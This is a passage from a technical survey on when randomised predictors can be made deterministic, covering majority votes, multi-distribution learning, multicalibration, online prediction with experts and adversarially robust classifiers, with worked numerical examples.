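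Inputs can also share a coin flip, as long as no group that shares one has a large probability. Suppose every patient in the two hospitals has a record number, and the 1,000 possible endings from 000 to 999 are equally common in each hospital. For each ending, independently choose predictor A with probability 1/3 and B otherwise, and keep the resulting list of choices. The probability that the risk exceeds 7/15 + 0.05, or about 0.517, in at least one hospital is at most 2 × e⁻⁵, or about 1.3%. So some list gives a deterministic rule with a risk of at most 0.517 in both hospitals, whereas the best deterministic guarantee before was 0.6.

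Unlike the time of the coin toss, the record numbers can be related to the patients' health, because the random choice for each ending is independent of everything else. The guarantee still holds if the opponent reads the finished list before choosing a hospital, since the rule's risk is at most 0.517 at both hospitals. But it doesn't cover an opponent who can choose the patients' record numbers, because that opponent would be choosing from more than two populations.

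Continuous inputs can be grouped in the same way. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026) cuts normally distributed inputs into slices along one coordinate and fixes one choice per slice. For a tolerance of 0.05 and a failure probability of 1%, each slice can have a probability of at most about 1 in 4,240.

Someone who knows the populations can do much better than random flips. The Shapley–Folkman theorem concerns sums formed by taking one point from each of many sets in m dimensions. Any average of such sums equals a single sum in which at most m of the sets contribute an average of their points, and every other set contributes one of its points. *A New Proof of the Lyapunov Convexity Theorem* (Tardella, 1990) derives Lyapunov's theorem from this result.

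With two labels, each input corresponds to two points, one per label, whose coordinates are its contributions to the m risks. So with 1,000 equally likely inputs and ten populations, any randomised predictor has the same ten risks as one that flips coins on at most ten inputs. Replacing each of those coins with its likelier result changes any risk by at most 10 × 0.001 × 1/2 = 0.005, a tenth of the tolerance used above. In the hospital example, at most two groups would still need a coin, and some list of endings has a risk below 0.468 in both hospitals, almost exactly the value of the game. Finding that list requires the error rates of A and B for each ending in each hospital. Random flips don't require these rates, so they suit learning algorithms, which have only a sample.

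### Majority vote

None of this helps when a single input has much of the probability and the answer must be a label, but a majority vote still gives a guarantee. For each input, it outputs the label that the mixture is more likely to give, breaking ties in any fixed way.

Suppose there are two labels. If the vote is wrong about an example, at least half of the mixture's probability is on predictors that are also wrong about it. The vote's loss on that example is 1 and the mixture's expected loss is at least 1/2, so the vote's loss is at most twice the mixture's. The same bound holds where the vote is right, because its loss is 0. Averaging over examples shows that the vote's risk is at most twice the mixture's on every population. So if the mixture has worst-case risk V, the vote is a deterministic predictor with worst-case risk at most 2V.

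*On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) credits this bound to John Langford and John Shawe-Taylor (2002). *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues, 2020) derives it from Markov's inequality and shows that it also holds for more than two labels if the vote picks the label with the most weight.

The bound holds for any population and is useful when V is small. If V is 0.001, the vote errs at most 0.2% of the time, while the 1,000 fixed coin flips guarantee only that the error rate is at most 5.1%.

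In some problems the factor of two is reached, and no deterministic predictor can improve on the vote. Suppose one input makes up 20% of each of two populations, and its label is 1 in the first and 0 in the second. All other inputs have the same label in both populations, and the mixture predicts them correctly. Flipping a fair coin on the first input gives a risk of 0.1 in both populations. A deterministic predictor must pick one label for it, so its risk is at least 0.2 in one of them.

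Blanc recounts how Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz used such an input to study learning from corrupted data. An opponent who can corrupt 10% of the examples can switch half of the disputed input's labels. The data then look the same whichever population is the true one, so collecting more doesn't help. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz showed that when the opponent can corrupt a share η of the labels and nothing else, the lowest possible error for deterministic predictors is 2η. Blanc proves that randomised predictors can reduce it to η.

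Blanc finds this lower bound for deterministic predictors unsatisfactory, partly because in practice a learner could memorise the labels of heavy inputs. But in the example the observed labels of the disputed input are evenly split, so memorising them would not help, and the learner would need a correct label from another source.

The predictor can vote only on the heavy inputs and use coins fixed in advance for the rest. Voting at most doubles the risk from heavy inputs, and the fixed coins add at most the tolerance. If the mixture's risk is 0.15, including 0.02 from heavy inputs, the combined predictor's risk is at most 0.17 plus the tolerance, compared with a bound of 0.30 for voting on every input.

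The vote often does much better than the bound. In an example from Masegosa and colleagues, M predictors, with M at least 3, each err on 1/M of the inputs, with no overlap. A random member has a risk of 1/M, but the vote is never wrong. The vote also makes no errors with the 100 predictors of Larsen and colleagues, each of which fails completely on one population, because on every input 99 of them are right.

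Masegosa and colleagues therefore use a second bound, which accounts for whether the predictors make the same mistakes. The vote's risk is at most four times the probability that two predictors drawn independently are both wrong. With ten predictors that never err together, the second bound is 4/100 = 0.04, while the first is 0.2. If all the predictors are identical, the second bound is twice as large as the first.

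The vote can also be much worse than the mixture. In the hospital example, B has probability two thirds for every patient, so the vote always gives B's answer and its worst-case risk is 0.6. That is within the bound of 14/15 but higher than the 0.517 that the list of record numbers guarantees.

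## Deterministic predictors for several populations or tests at once

The methods in the last section start from a known mixture. A learning algorithm doesn't know the distributions and must use examples to find a predictor that works on several populations or passes several statistical tests. Requiring the predictor to be deterministic can increase the number of examples or the computing time needed.

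### One population and several populations

With one population, a learner never needs to output a randomised predictor, because the best predictor in a mixture does at least as well as the mixture, and fresh examples show which one that is. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 8,000 fresh examples are enough to choose one of 100 predictors that is within 0.05 of the best with 99% probability. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, mention this as a reason to expect randomising not to matter when learning from a batch of examples.

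The best predictor in a class H for one population may be terrible for another. In multi-distribution learning, the learner gets examples from each of k populations and must return a predictor whose worst-case risk across them is at most ε above that of the best single predictor in H. A common approach is to play the repeated game from the proof of von Neumann's theorem, but with the opponent doing the reweighting, and to output an equal mixture of the learner's replies.

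The benchmark is the best deterministic predictor in H, so a deterministic predictor that meets the guarantee always exists, and the difficulty is in finding one.

Drawing one member of the mixture and keeping it gives only a weak guarantee. Suppose the mixture's risk is at most 0.02 on each of ten populations. By Markov's inequality, a random member has a risk of 0.4 or more on any given population with probability at most 1/20. So its risk is below 0.4 on all ten with probability at least 1/2, but 0.4 is twenty times the mixture's 0.02. Larsen and colleagues point out that their example with k predictors is almost as bad as this guarantee allows, since each member errs k times as often as the mixture on one population.

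### Why researchers want deterministic outputs

Noarov and Roth argue that random predictions make auditing, reproducing results and acting on the predictions harder, and that two identical people can get different predictions by chance. Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, similarly wants the same patient always to get the same prediction.

*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) makes determinism a basic requirement of any prediction task, because "identical items must be treated identically". It also argues that random answers are less accurate than a constant one. That is true of average accuracy in one population but not of the lowest accuracy across several, as the example of the two hospitals showed.

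Security is another reason to derandomise. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* points out that a randomised classifier that is 99% accurate on every input will probably fail if an attacker tries a few hundred times. With 300 attempts at the same input, the chance of at least one error is about 95%. But an attacker who finds one input that a deterministic classifier gets wrong can use that input every time.

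A deterministic predictor can still treat similar people differently. In the hospital example, the fixed list of record numbers could assign predictor A to a patient whose number ends in 417 and predictor B to one with the same symptoms whose number ends in 418. Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan noticed that their own method for derandomising classifiers typically gives similar people very different predictions. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* studies their question of whether a method can avoid this.

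### Why the search can be computationally hard

Larsen and colleagues proved, under a standard assumption about computation, that no fast algorithm can derandomise multi-distribution learning in general. Their proof uses a problem about splitting groups in half.

Take n inputs and a collection of groups of these inputs. For each group, define two populations that draw an input at random from the group, one with every label 1 and the other with every label 0. If a deterministic predictor answers 1 on a share s of the group, its risks on the two populations are 1 − s and s. Its worst-case risk is therefore 1/2 only if it answers 1 on exactly half of every group. A predictor that flips a coin for every prediction has risk 1/2 on all the populations, and the learner doesn't have to find a way to split every group in half.

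With four inputs and the groups {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} and {4, 1}, a predictor can answer 1 on inputs 1 and 3 and 0 on the others, so the two inputs in each group get different answers. With three inputs and the groups {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, every deterministic predictor gives both inputs in some group the same answer, so its worst-case risk is 1.

Pairs are easy to check, but larger groups are not. Charikar, Newman and Nikolov proved that it is NP-hard to tell whether some labelling splits every group exactly or every labelling leaves some group unbalanced by order √n. (NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.) In the second case, every deterministic predictor has a worst-case risk of at least 1/2 plus an amount of order 1/√n. Suppose the class H can label the n inputs in every way. If an exact split exists, a learner that meets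 its guarantee must return a deterministic predictor with a worst-case risk below 1/2 + ε. For small enough ε, running the learner and checking its predictor's risk would therefore solve the NP-hard problem.

So unless fast randomised algorithms exist for all NP problems, either training or prediction takes more than polynomial time as k, 1/ε and the VC dimension d of H grow together. This is true even if the learner knows all the populations exactly, so more data wouldn't help. The result also rules out fast majority votes. It doesn't depend on the risks being near 1/2, because adding one easy input that makes up 90% of every population lowers them to about 0.05.

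The result doesn't contradict the last section, where fixing one coin flip for each of 1,000 equally likely inputs came within 0.05 on ten populations. For populations spread out like this, the search can be hard only at tolerances smaller than those random flips achieve.

### Populations that agree on the labels

In the hardness proof, the same input has label 1 in one population and label 0 in another. Larsen and colleagues also studied populations that agree on labels, where each input has the same probability of label 1 in all of them and only the frequencies of the inputs differ. Two hospitals could fit this description if the same symptoms meant the same chance of disease in both but one treated older patients. The method has three steps:

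1. Run a randomised learner to get a mixture whose worst-case risk is within ε/2 of the best in H.
2. Draw more examples from each population, of order 1/ε² apart from logarithmic factors. If an input's labels clearly lean one way, always give it the commoner label.
3. For every other input, draw one predictor from the mixture and record its answer.

Suppose an input has probability w in some population and its label is 1 with probability 1/2 + β. Changing the predictor's answer on this input changes the risk by 2|β|w. To detect a bias of β, the sample must contain the input on the order of 1/β² times. The expected number of times it appears is proportional to w, so step 2 catches every input for which wβ² is above roughly ε². The coin flips in step 3 then affect only inputs with a smaller wβ². Their squared effects on the risk, (2βw)², add up to at most about 4ε², because each is 4w times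 wβ² and the probabilities w sum to at most 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, with the right logarithmic factors, the total change stays below ε/2 on every population.

Suppose one input makes up 20% of a population. If its labels are evenly split, either answer adds 0.1 to the error, so the choice doesn't matter. If 60% of its labels are 1, then about 240 of its roughly 400 appearances among 2,000 examples have label 1. That is four standard deviations from an even split, so the method fixes the answer at 1. No fixed answer is safe if the label is 1 in one population and 0 in another, as it was for the disputed input in the last section.

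The method requires a finite set of possible inputs, but its running time grows only with the logarithm of the set's size. Step 2 uses about k/ε² extra examples in total. The best randomised learners need about (d + k)/ε² examples, so in this setting producing a deterministic predictor increases the number of examples by at most logarithmic factors.

### How many examples a deterministic output needs

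If the populations may disagree, the number of examples needed is only partly known. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (2023) proves that a learner that must output a single member of H can need on the order of dk/ε² examples. With d = 50 and k = 20, dk is 1,000 and d + k is 70, so this is about fourteen times as many as (d + k)/ε², ignoring constants.

Noarov and Roth, and later Lu and colleagues, describe this as a setting where deterministic predictors can need more examples. The theorem doesn't quite show this, because it covers only predictors in H, and a vote among members of H is deterministic but usually lies outside H. Larsen and colleagues left open whether a deterministic predictor of any kind can match the randomised sample size if computing time is unlimited. Their hardness theorem doesn't answer this because it concerns computing time, not sample size.

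Okoroafor settles a related problem in which the learner must do well on many overlapping groups within one population, such as older patients or the patients of one clinic. On each group, the predictor is compared with the best member of H for that group. Let d_G and d_H be the VC dimensions of the class of groups and of H. Learning a randomised predictor takes about (d_G + d_H)/ε² examples, and so does learning a deterministic one if a computer can sort the inputs in some order. Because the groups all belong to one population, an input's label distribution is the same in every group that contains it.

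The deterministic predictor is slower to use, however. The randomised predictor is an equal mixture of n simpler predictors, each built from n stored pairs of a group and a hypothesis. A randomised prediction uses only one of these predictors, so it evaluates n pairs, whereas the deterministic predictor has to evaluate all n². With n = 10,000, that is 100 million evaluations per prediction instead of 10,000.

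### Calibration as a set of tests

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the forecasts imply. For example, it should rain on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between each forecast value and the average outcome when the forecaster gives it, weighted by how often the forecaster gives that value.

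A forecaster can be calibrated overall but not for a particular group. Multicalibration error is therefore the largest calibration error over a list of groups, where each group's error counts only its members.

If the forecasts come from a finite list, calibration error is the largest of several average losses, rather than a single one. Each loss comes from a pattern of signs, which gives every forecast value either +1 or −1. The loss is the difference between forecast and outcome, multiplied by the sign for that forecast. The pattern with the largest average loss makes the average difference at each forecast value count as positive, so its average loss is the calibration error. For forecasts of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 patterns. Each combination of a pattern and a group is a test, and the tests play the part that the hospitals played earlier. Again, a mixture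 can do better on its worst test than any of its members does on its own worst test.

Noarov and Roth give an example with two inputs, each with probability 1/2. The outcome is always 0 for the first input and always 1 for the second. For the first input, a randomised forecaster predicts 1/3 with probability 2/3, and predicts 2/3 otherwise. For the second, it swaps these probabilities. When the forecast is 1/3, the input is the second one a third of the time, so the average outcome is 1/3. Similarly, the average outcome is 2/3 when the forecast is 2/3, so the calibration error is zero.

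To derandomise this forecaster by fixing its coins, we must choose one of its two values for each input:

| Forecast for the first input | Forecast for the second input | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Every choice has an error of at least 1/6. Averaging the forecasts helped with squared error, but here it gives 4/9 for the first input and 5/9 for the second, and raises the calibration error to 4/9.

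Some deterministic forecasts are still perfectly calibrated here, such as 1/2 for both inputs, or 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The example shows only that we can't always get a good deterministic forecaster by choosing among a randomised one's forecasts.

### How confidence intervals remove the randomness

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that learning a predictor with multicalibration error ε takes about ε⁻³ examples, but its method produces a randomised predictor. The paper leaves open whether a deterministic predictor can be learned from as few examples. The best deterministic methods at the time needed about ε⁻⁶, which for ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, means a million examples instead of a thousand.

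Noarov and Roth calculate that estimating the average outcome directly for common inputs and fixing the coins for rare ones fails for some inputs in between. Fixing the coins is safe only for inputs with a probability below about ε³, because with about 1/ε forecast values the fixed coins must pass the tests for about 2^(1/ε) sign patterns at once. Estimating an average outcome to within ε takes about ε⁻² sightings of an input, so with ε⁻³ examples it works only for inputs with a probability above about ε. For ε = 0.1, neither method works for inputs with a probability between 0.001 and 0.1. Closing this gap with more data would take about ε⁻⁵ examples, or 100,000.

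Noarov and Roth instead count how often each input appears in the sample and compute a confidence interval for its average outcome. An input that appears 50 times gets an interval extending about 0.14 on either side of the observed average, ignoring logarithmic factors, while one that appears once or never gets the whole range from 0 to 1. The randomised forecaster may then predict only values in or very near an input's interval, so it randomises less on common inputs.

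With N examples, an input of probability p appears about Np times, so its interval has a width of order 1/√(Np). Fixing its coin changes a test's result by an amount of order p/√(Np), whose square is p/N. These squares add up to at most 1/N over all inputs, for any distribution. To pass 2^(1/ε) tests at once within ε, 1/N must be below about ε³, so about ε⁻³ examples are enough. In the example with two inputs, the intervals soon shrink towards 0 and 1, which rules out the forecasts 1/3 and 2/3.

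A minimax argument shows that the restricted forecaster can still be calibrated. Suppose that a combination of tests gives each forecast value v a weight c(v) between −1 and 1, and that forecasting v for an input with average outcome m gives a loss of c(v) × (v − m). If we knew m, forecasting the nearest value on the list would give almost no loss. By von Neumann's theorem, some randomised forecast therefore gives almost no expected loss whatever m is. For example, if two neighbouring values u < v have weights +1 and −1, choosing between them by a fair coin gives an expected loss of ½(u − m) − ½(v − m) = −½(v − u), which doesn't depend on m. The argument still works when forecasts are restricted to the interval, as long as m is inside it. The learner finds each forecast by solving a small linear program, with one constraint for each end of the interval.

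The finished method splits its examples into three parts. It uses the first to build the intervals and the second to learn the randomised forecaster, round by round, as the weights on the tests change. It sorts the third part into a fixed order, which divides the inputs not seen in the first part into small cells. All inputs in a cell share one fixed random draw. This gives a deterministic predictor with the optimal sample complexity of about ε⁻³, so randomness reduces the number of examples needed for multicalibration by at most logarithmic factors.

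### A guarantee for which determinism costs examples

Lu and colleagues found that deterministic predictors do need more examples than randomised ones to meet a weaker guarantee, called calibrated multiaccuracy. A forecaster is multiaccurate if its errors are uncorrelated with every test on a list, where a test gives each input a number between −1 and 1. For example, if a test is 1 for patients over 65 and 0 for everyone else, the average forecast for patients over 65 must match their average outcome. Calibrated multiaccuracy also requires calibration over the whole population, but not within each group.

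Suppose that two equally large groups each get forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8 equally often. In the first group, the event never happens after a forecast of 0.2 and always happens after 0.8. In the second group, it happens 40% of the time after 0.2 and 60% after 0.8. Overall, the event happens 20% of the time after 0.2 and 80% after 0.8, so the forecaster is calibrated. It is also multiaccurate, because the average forecast and the average outcome are both 0.5 in each group. But it isn't multicalibrated, because the event never happens in the first group when the forecast is 0.2.

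Let A be the natural logarithm of the number of tests. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors in ε, the numbers of examples needed are:

- A/ε² + ε^(−5/2) for a randomised predictor
- A/ε² + A^(1/3) × ε^(−8/3) for a deterministic predictor

Both methods first learn a score for each input and then convert the scores into a limited number of forecast values. The randomised method rounds each score up or down at random so that its average stays the same. If 0.3 and 0.4 are neighbouring forecast values, a score of 0.37 becomes 0.4 with probability 0.7 and 0.3 otherwise. Multiaccuracy depends only on the average forecast for each input, so the rounding doesn't affect it. For calibration, a forecast of 0.4 combines scores from just below and just above it, and with well-chosen values the errors from the two sides nearly cancel. With m forecast values, this leaves an error of order 1/m²,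 while ordinary rounding can leave 1/m. Learning the scores from n examples adds an error of about √(m/n). The two errors balance when m is about n^(1/5), which gives a total error of about n^(−2/5), so reaching error ε takes about ε^(−5/2) examples.

The deterministic method sorts most inputs into K categories and replaces the scores in each category with their average. The averages are calibrated to the scores, but averaging can add multiaccuracy error. A careful choice of categories keeps the added error to order √(A/K³). Keeping this error below ε requires K to be about (A/ε²)^(1/3), and learning the scores then takes about K/ε² examples.

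Lu and colleagues proved that no deterministic method can do much better. Their proof uses R ordered inputs whose average outcomes rise in known steps of order 1/R, with each average also shifted up or down by an unknown amount of order ε. Multiaccuracy keeps the forecasts close to the known steps, so if R isn't too large, most inputs must have a forecast value of their own. Calibration then applies to each of those inputs separately, and a forecast can be calibrated only if it reveals the direction of the input's shift. Learning R directions takes on the order of R/ε² examples. The argument works for R up to about A^(1/3) × ε^(−2/3), which gives the deterministic bound. A randomised predictor avoids this bound because it can use the same forecast values for several neighbouring inputs while keeping their average forecasts distinct.

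The lower bound applies when A is between about ln(1/ε) and 1/ε, and to the worst family of tests of each size. For ε = 0.001, the formulas give:

| A (natural logarithm of the number of tests) | Randomised | Deterministic |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (about 1,100 tests) | 39 million | 198 million |
| 100 | 132 million | 564 million |
| 1,000 | 1.03 billion | 2 billion |

The ratio shrinks from about 5 to 2. At A = 1/ε, both rates are of the same order as the multicalibration rate, ε⁻³. At practical values of ε, the unknown constants could matter as much as the gap. The deterministic method can also take exponential time, while the randomised one is efficient.

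Lu and colleagues leave open what happens when the number of tests stays constant as ε shrinks. If the tests are a constant number of yes-or-no groups, about ε⁻² examples are enough. For example, three groups divide the population into at most eight parts, and a predictor that forecasts the average outcome of each part is deterministic and multicalibrated.

### Two tests that defeat every single predictor

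Casacuberta and colleagues ran into the same problem with a learning method that repeatedly calls a subroutine for multiaccurate predictors. Each round combines the predictors returned so far into a new forecaster, and the final output is the forecaster from a randomly chosen round. With a single convex loss, a few more labelled examples are enough to find one round whose forecaster does well by itself.

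With two goals, there may be no single round whose forecaster meets both. In one construction with two calibration tests, the forecaster from every round fails at least one test by a constant amount, however many rounds there are. Choosing a round at random gives a small error on both tests if the method takes small enough steps and runs for long enough, because errors in opposite directions cancel across the rounds. The rounds correspond to A and B in the hospital example, and the two tests to the hospitals.

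They can still derandomise the output in some cases by fixing one draw for each small piece of the inputs, as with the record numbers. The finished forecaster then uses different rounds for different inputs. They assume the learner knows how the inputs are distributed, so finding suitable pieces takes no extra labelled examples.

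## Prediction against an opponent who reacts

In the hospital example, the guarantee for the list of record numbers holds even if the opponent reads the list, because the opponent can't choose the patients' numbers. In other problems, the opponent chooses again after every prediction or alters the inputs. How much randomising helps then depends on what the opponent knows when choosing.

### What the opponent knows

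Suppose a predictor must guess a bit, 0 or 1, in each of 100 rounds, and an opponent who knows the predictor's method decides the right answers. The loss is the number of wrong guesses. There are three common assumptions about the opponent:

- An oblivious opponent fixes all 100 answers before the first round.
- An adaptive opponent chooses each answer after seeing the earlier guesses.
- An opponent who sees the coin knows the current guess as well.

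| Opponent | Deterministic predictor | One coin flip, used in every round | New coin flip in every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | 100 errors | 50 expected | 50 expected |
| Adaptive | 100 errors | 99.5 expected | 50 expected |
| Sees the coin | 100 errors | 100 errors | 100 errors |

A predictor that flips one coin and guesses the result in all 100 rounds is right half the time on average if the opponent fixed the sequence in advance. But an adaptive opponent learns the result from the first guess and can make the other 99 wrong.

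Yao's principle applies directly to an oblivious opponent, where each case is a sequence of answers. It also applies to an adaptive opponent if each case is a complete plan that gives an answer for every possible history of guesses. The table of losses then has a column for each plan, and the proofs don't change. The principle doesn't apply to an opponent who sees how the coin lands. Randomising doesn't help against that opponent, as in the hospital example.

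An adaptive opponent is no more dangerous than an oblivious one if the predictor flips a new coin in every round and sets its probabilities from the earlier answers alone, because its past guesses then tell the opponent nothing more about its later ones. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) models randomised predictors this way. In each round the predictor announces a probability p of guessing 1, the opponent picks the answer y, and the loss is |y − p|, the chance of a wrong guess.

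An opponent may also tamper with the training examples. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) points out that the risk of a randomised learner then has several possible definitions, depending on whether the opponent sees the learner's randomness.

### Weighted majority

No predictor can guarantee fewer than 50 expected errors in the guessing game, so researchers usually compare a predictor with a group of experts who also guess in each round. The regret is the predictor's number of errors minus that of the best expert. With two experts, one who always says 0 and one who always says 1, exactly one is wrong in each of the 100 rounds, so the better one errs at most 50 times. The opponent can make a deterministic predictor wrong in every round, so the predictor's regret can be at least 50, or at least T/2 in a game of T rounds.

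The weighted majority algorithm weights n experts much as the builder weighted predictors in the repeated-play proof of von Neumann's theorem. Yudkowsky's LessWrong post is named after it. Each expert starts with weight 1, and each wrong guess multiplies that weight by a factor β between 0 and 1. The deterministic version makes the guess backed by more total weight. The randomised version picks an expert with probability proportional to weight and repeats that expert's guess.

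Suppose the best expert errs k times, so that the total weight never falls below βᵏ. Whenever the deterministic version errs, at least half of the weight was on the wrong answer, so the total shrinks at least by the factor (1 + β)/2. After M errors it is at most n × ((1 + β)/2)ᴹ, and comparing this with βᵏ gives

M ≤ (k ln(1/β) + ln n) / ln(2/(1 + β)).

In the randomised version, if a share F of the weight is on the wrong answer, the chance of an error is F and the total shrinks by the factor 1 − (1 − β)F, which is at most exp(−(1 − β)F). Adding up the F's gives the expected number of errors, so

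expected errors ≤ (k ln(1/β) + ln n) / (1 − β).

With 16 experts, k = 10 and β = 1/2, the bounds are 33 errors for the deterministic version and 19.4 expected errors for the randomised one. If k is large and β is close to 1, the bounds approach 2k and k.

Deterministic predictors can't avoid the factor of two. With the two constant experts and 2k + 1 rounds, the opponent can make any deterministic predictor wrong in every round, while one of the experts errs at most k times. Filmus and colleagues warn that a factor of two isn't small. If a randomised predictor has an error rate of 25%, the corresponding deterministic rate is 50%, which is no better than guessing.

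### Random answers and the square-root bound

In the proof of von Neumann's theorem by repeated play, a randomised predictor has regret at most √(T ln(n)/2) over T rounds with n experts, which is 5.9 for two experts and 100 rounds. Yao's inequality shows that this bound can't be improved much. The best expert's errors depend only on the answers, so we can treat regret as the loss in Yao's inequality and look for a hard distribution of answers.

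If every answer is a fair coin flip, every deterministic predictor makes T/2 errors on average over T rounds. The better of the two constant experts makes slightly fewer, because the numbers of zeros and ones are rarely equal. In 100 flips, the less common result comes up 46.02 times on average, which is the better expert's average number of errors. Every deterministic predictor therefore has an average regret of 3.98, and by Yao's inequality every randomised predictor has an expected regret of at least 3.98 on some sequence. For T rounds the bound is about 0.4√T, or 40 for 10,000 rounds.

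The bound grows with the number of experts. If n experts also guess at random, the luckiest of them beats T/2 by about √(T ln(n)/2) when T and n are large, which matches the upper bound.

### Swapping the order of moves in every round

For the guessing game with two constant experts, 3.98 is the exact value. We can prove this by starting from the last round. Let V₀ and V₁ be the regret that the rest of the game will add if the current answer is 0 or 1, with the best expert's errors subtracted at the end. If the predictor guesses 1 with probability p, the answer 0 leads to p + V₀ and the answer 1 leads to 1 − p + V₁. These are equal when

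p = (1 + V₁ − V₀)/2,

and both are then 1/2 + (V₀ + V₁)/2. This p is always between 0 and 1, because changing one answer changes the best expert's number of errors by at most 1. So each round adds half an error and averages the two possible futures, just as if a fair coin had chosen the answer. Working back to the first round, the value is T/2 minus the best expert's average number of errors over all 2ᵀ sequences.

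With three rounds, the value is 3/2 − 3/4 = 3/4, and the best predictor is:

| Earlier answers | Probability of guessing 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 3/4 |
| 0, 0 | 0 |
| One of each | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 |

If the answers are 1, 0, 1, for example, the expected number of errors is 1/2 + 3/4 + 1/2 = 7/4. The better expert makes one error, so the regret is 3/4. The regret is also 3/4 on the other seven sequences.

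The sequential minimax theorem extends this to other losses and more possible answers. In the last round, the history is fixed and the game is an ordinary table, so by von Neumann's theorem the opponent can announce a distribution over answers first without doing worse. This gives every history a value. We add these values to the losses of the previous round, swap the order of moves there, and repeat this back to the first round. (If the sets of guesses or answers are infinite, every round needs conditions like those in Sion's theorem.) After all the swaps, the opponent announces the probabilities of each answer just before the predictor guesses, and these probabilities together define one distribution over sequences. The value is therefore the largest regret that any distribution over sequences can force on a predictor that knows the distribution and makes the best single guess in every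 round.

With ten rounds there are 1,023 possible histories, so swapping round by round uses 1,023 tables of two rows and two columns. We could also apply von Neumann's theorem once, to the whole game, but that table would have a row for each of the 2¹⁰²³ deterministic predictors.

*Efficient Transductive Online Learning via Randomized Rounding* (Cesa-Bianchi and Shamir, 2011) describes the best predictor for any group of experts whose guesses don't depend on earlier answers. The predictor's regret equals the group's Rademacher complexity, up to a factor for the scale of the loss. Rademacher complexity is a standard statistical measure of how well the best member of a group fits random signs on average.

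Calculating the exact probabilities requires averaging over exponentially many futures. Cesa-Bianchi and Shamir instead draw one random future and compare the best expert's errors when the next answer is 0 and when it is 1. If the predictor uses the same random future in every round, the expected regret still meets the bound on every fixed sequence. But an adaptive opponent could learn about that future from the early guesses, as with the single coin flip. Drawing a new future each round gives a guarantee that holds with high probability, but adds a term of order √T to the bound. They also adapt the method to other convex losses and use it to show that if the inputs are known in advance, an efficient method for learning from a batch of examples gives an efficient online predictor with regret of order √T. The earlier bound was of order T^(3/4). Ignoring constants, over 10,000 rounds this reduces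 the regret bound from 1,000 to 100.

### Exact mistake bounds

Filmus and colleagues put no limit on the number of rounds but assume that at least one expert errs at most k times. Suppose the opponent chooses every answer by a fair coin flip and stops as soon as one more random answer might leave no expert within the limit. Every predictor then errs with probability 1/2 in each round, so its expected number of errors is half the average number of rounds. By Yao's inequality, this is a lower bound on the worst-case expected errors of any randomised predictor. Filmus and colleagues proved that the bound is exact if the opponent asks the questions that make the game last longest on average, and that the same holds when any class of predictors replaces the experts. The best randomised predictor chooses p to equalise the two outcomes, as above.

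With the two constant experts and k = 1, the game always lasts at least two rounds. Half the time each expert then has one error, and there is one more round. Otherwise one expert has two errors, and the game goes on until the other one errs, which takes two more rounds on average. The average length is 3.5 rounds, so the value is 1.75 errors. For any k, Filmus and colleagues found the value

k + (k + 1/2) × C(2k, k)/4ᵏ,

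where C(2k, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from 2k. For k = 50 this is about 54.0, while the best deterministic predictor can be forced into 101 errors. Researchers had asked in the 1990s whether a randomised predictor could need only half as many errors as a good deterministic one, plus a constant. The formula shows that it can't, since its excess over half of 2k + 1 grows like √k.

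The randomised value is at least half the deterministic one, for the same reason that a majority vote at most doubles a mixture's risk. But the two can be almost equal. Suppose at most one of N items is marked, and the predictor must say of each item in turn whether it is the marked one. A deterministic predictor that always answers "no" makes at most one error. The best randomised predictor makes 1 − 1/2ᴺ errors in expectation in the worst case, which is 7/8 for three items.

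Following an expert picked at random isn't always the best strategy. Suppose one of 16 experts is never wrong, and the predictor follows a random expert from those with no errors so far. If exactly one of the remaining experts errs in each round until only one is left, the expected number of errors is 1/16 + 1/15 + … + 1/2, or about 2.38. In the worst case, the best randomised predictor makes 2 errors on average, and the best deterministic predictor makes 4. When 15 experts agree and one does not, a better randomised predictor always goes with the majority.

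### Classifiers and altered inputs

An attacker can often make an image classifier err by changing an image so slightly that people don't notice. To model this, researchers let the attacker replace each input with any input within a small distance of it. The classifier's risk is the largest chance of error the attacker can cause on each input, averaged over a fixed population. The attacker knows the classifier, including the probabilities it uses to randomise, but not the result of its random choice.

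Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, treated this as a game and concluded that some randomised classifier outperforms any given deterministic one. In their game the attacker is penalised, for example for the share of inputs changed, and therefore alters only inputs close enough to the classifier's boundary to cross it. The classifier's best reply is to switch its answers near the boundary, which gives the attacker a reason to change the attack, so no pair of deterministic choices is stable. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, they reported that their mixture of two classifiers was right on 55% of attacked images, compared with 42% for adversarial training, the usual defence, which trains a classifier on altered inputs.

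Even though the population is fixed, a mixture can do better than its best member, because the attacker can choose a different change for each member but only one change against the mixture. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) proved in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* that a mixture's risk is at most the average of its members' risks. It is lower than that average if there are inputs on which the attacker can fool several members separately but not all together.

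In one of their examples, one input has probability 1/2 and label 1, and three others have probability 1/6 each and label 0. The best classifiers with a straight boundary have a risk of 1/3. Two of these classifiers misclassify the same input of probability 1/6, but after different changes to it. Choosing between them with a fair coin halves the chance of error on that input, so the mixture's risk is 1/3 − 1/12 = 1/4.

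### Two labels

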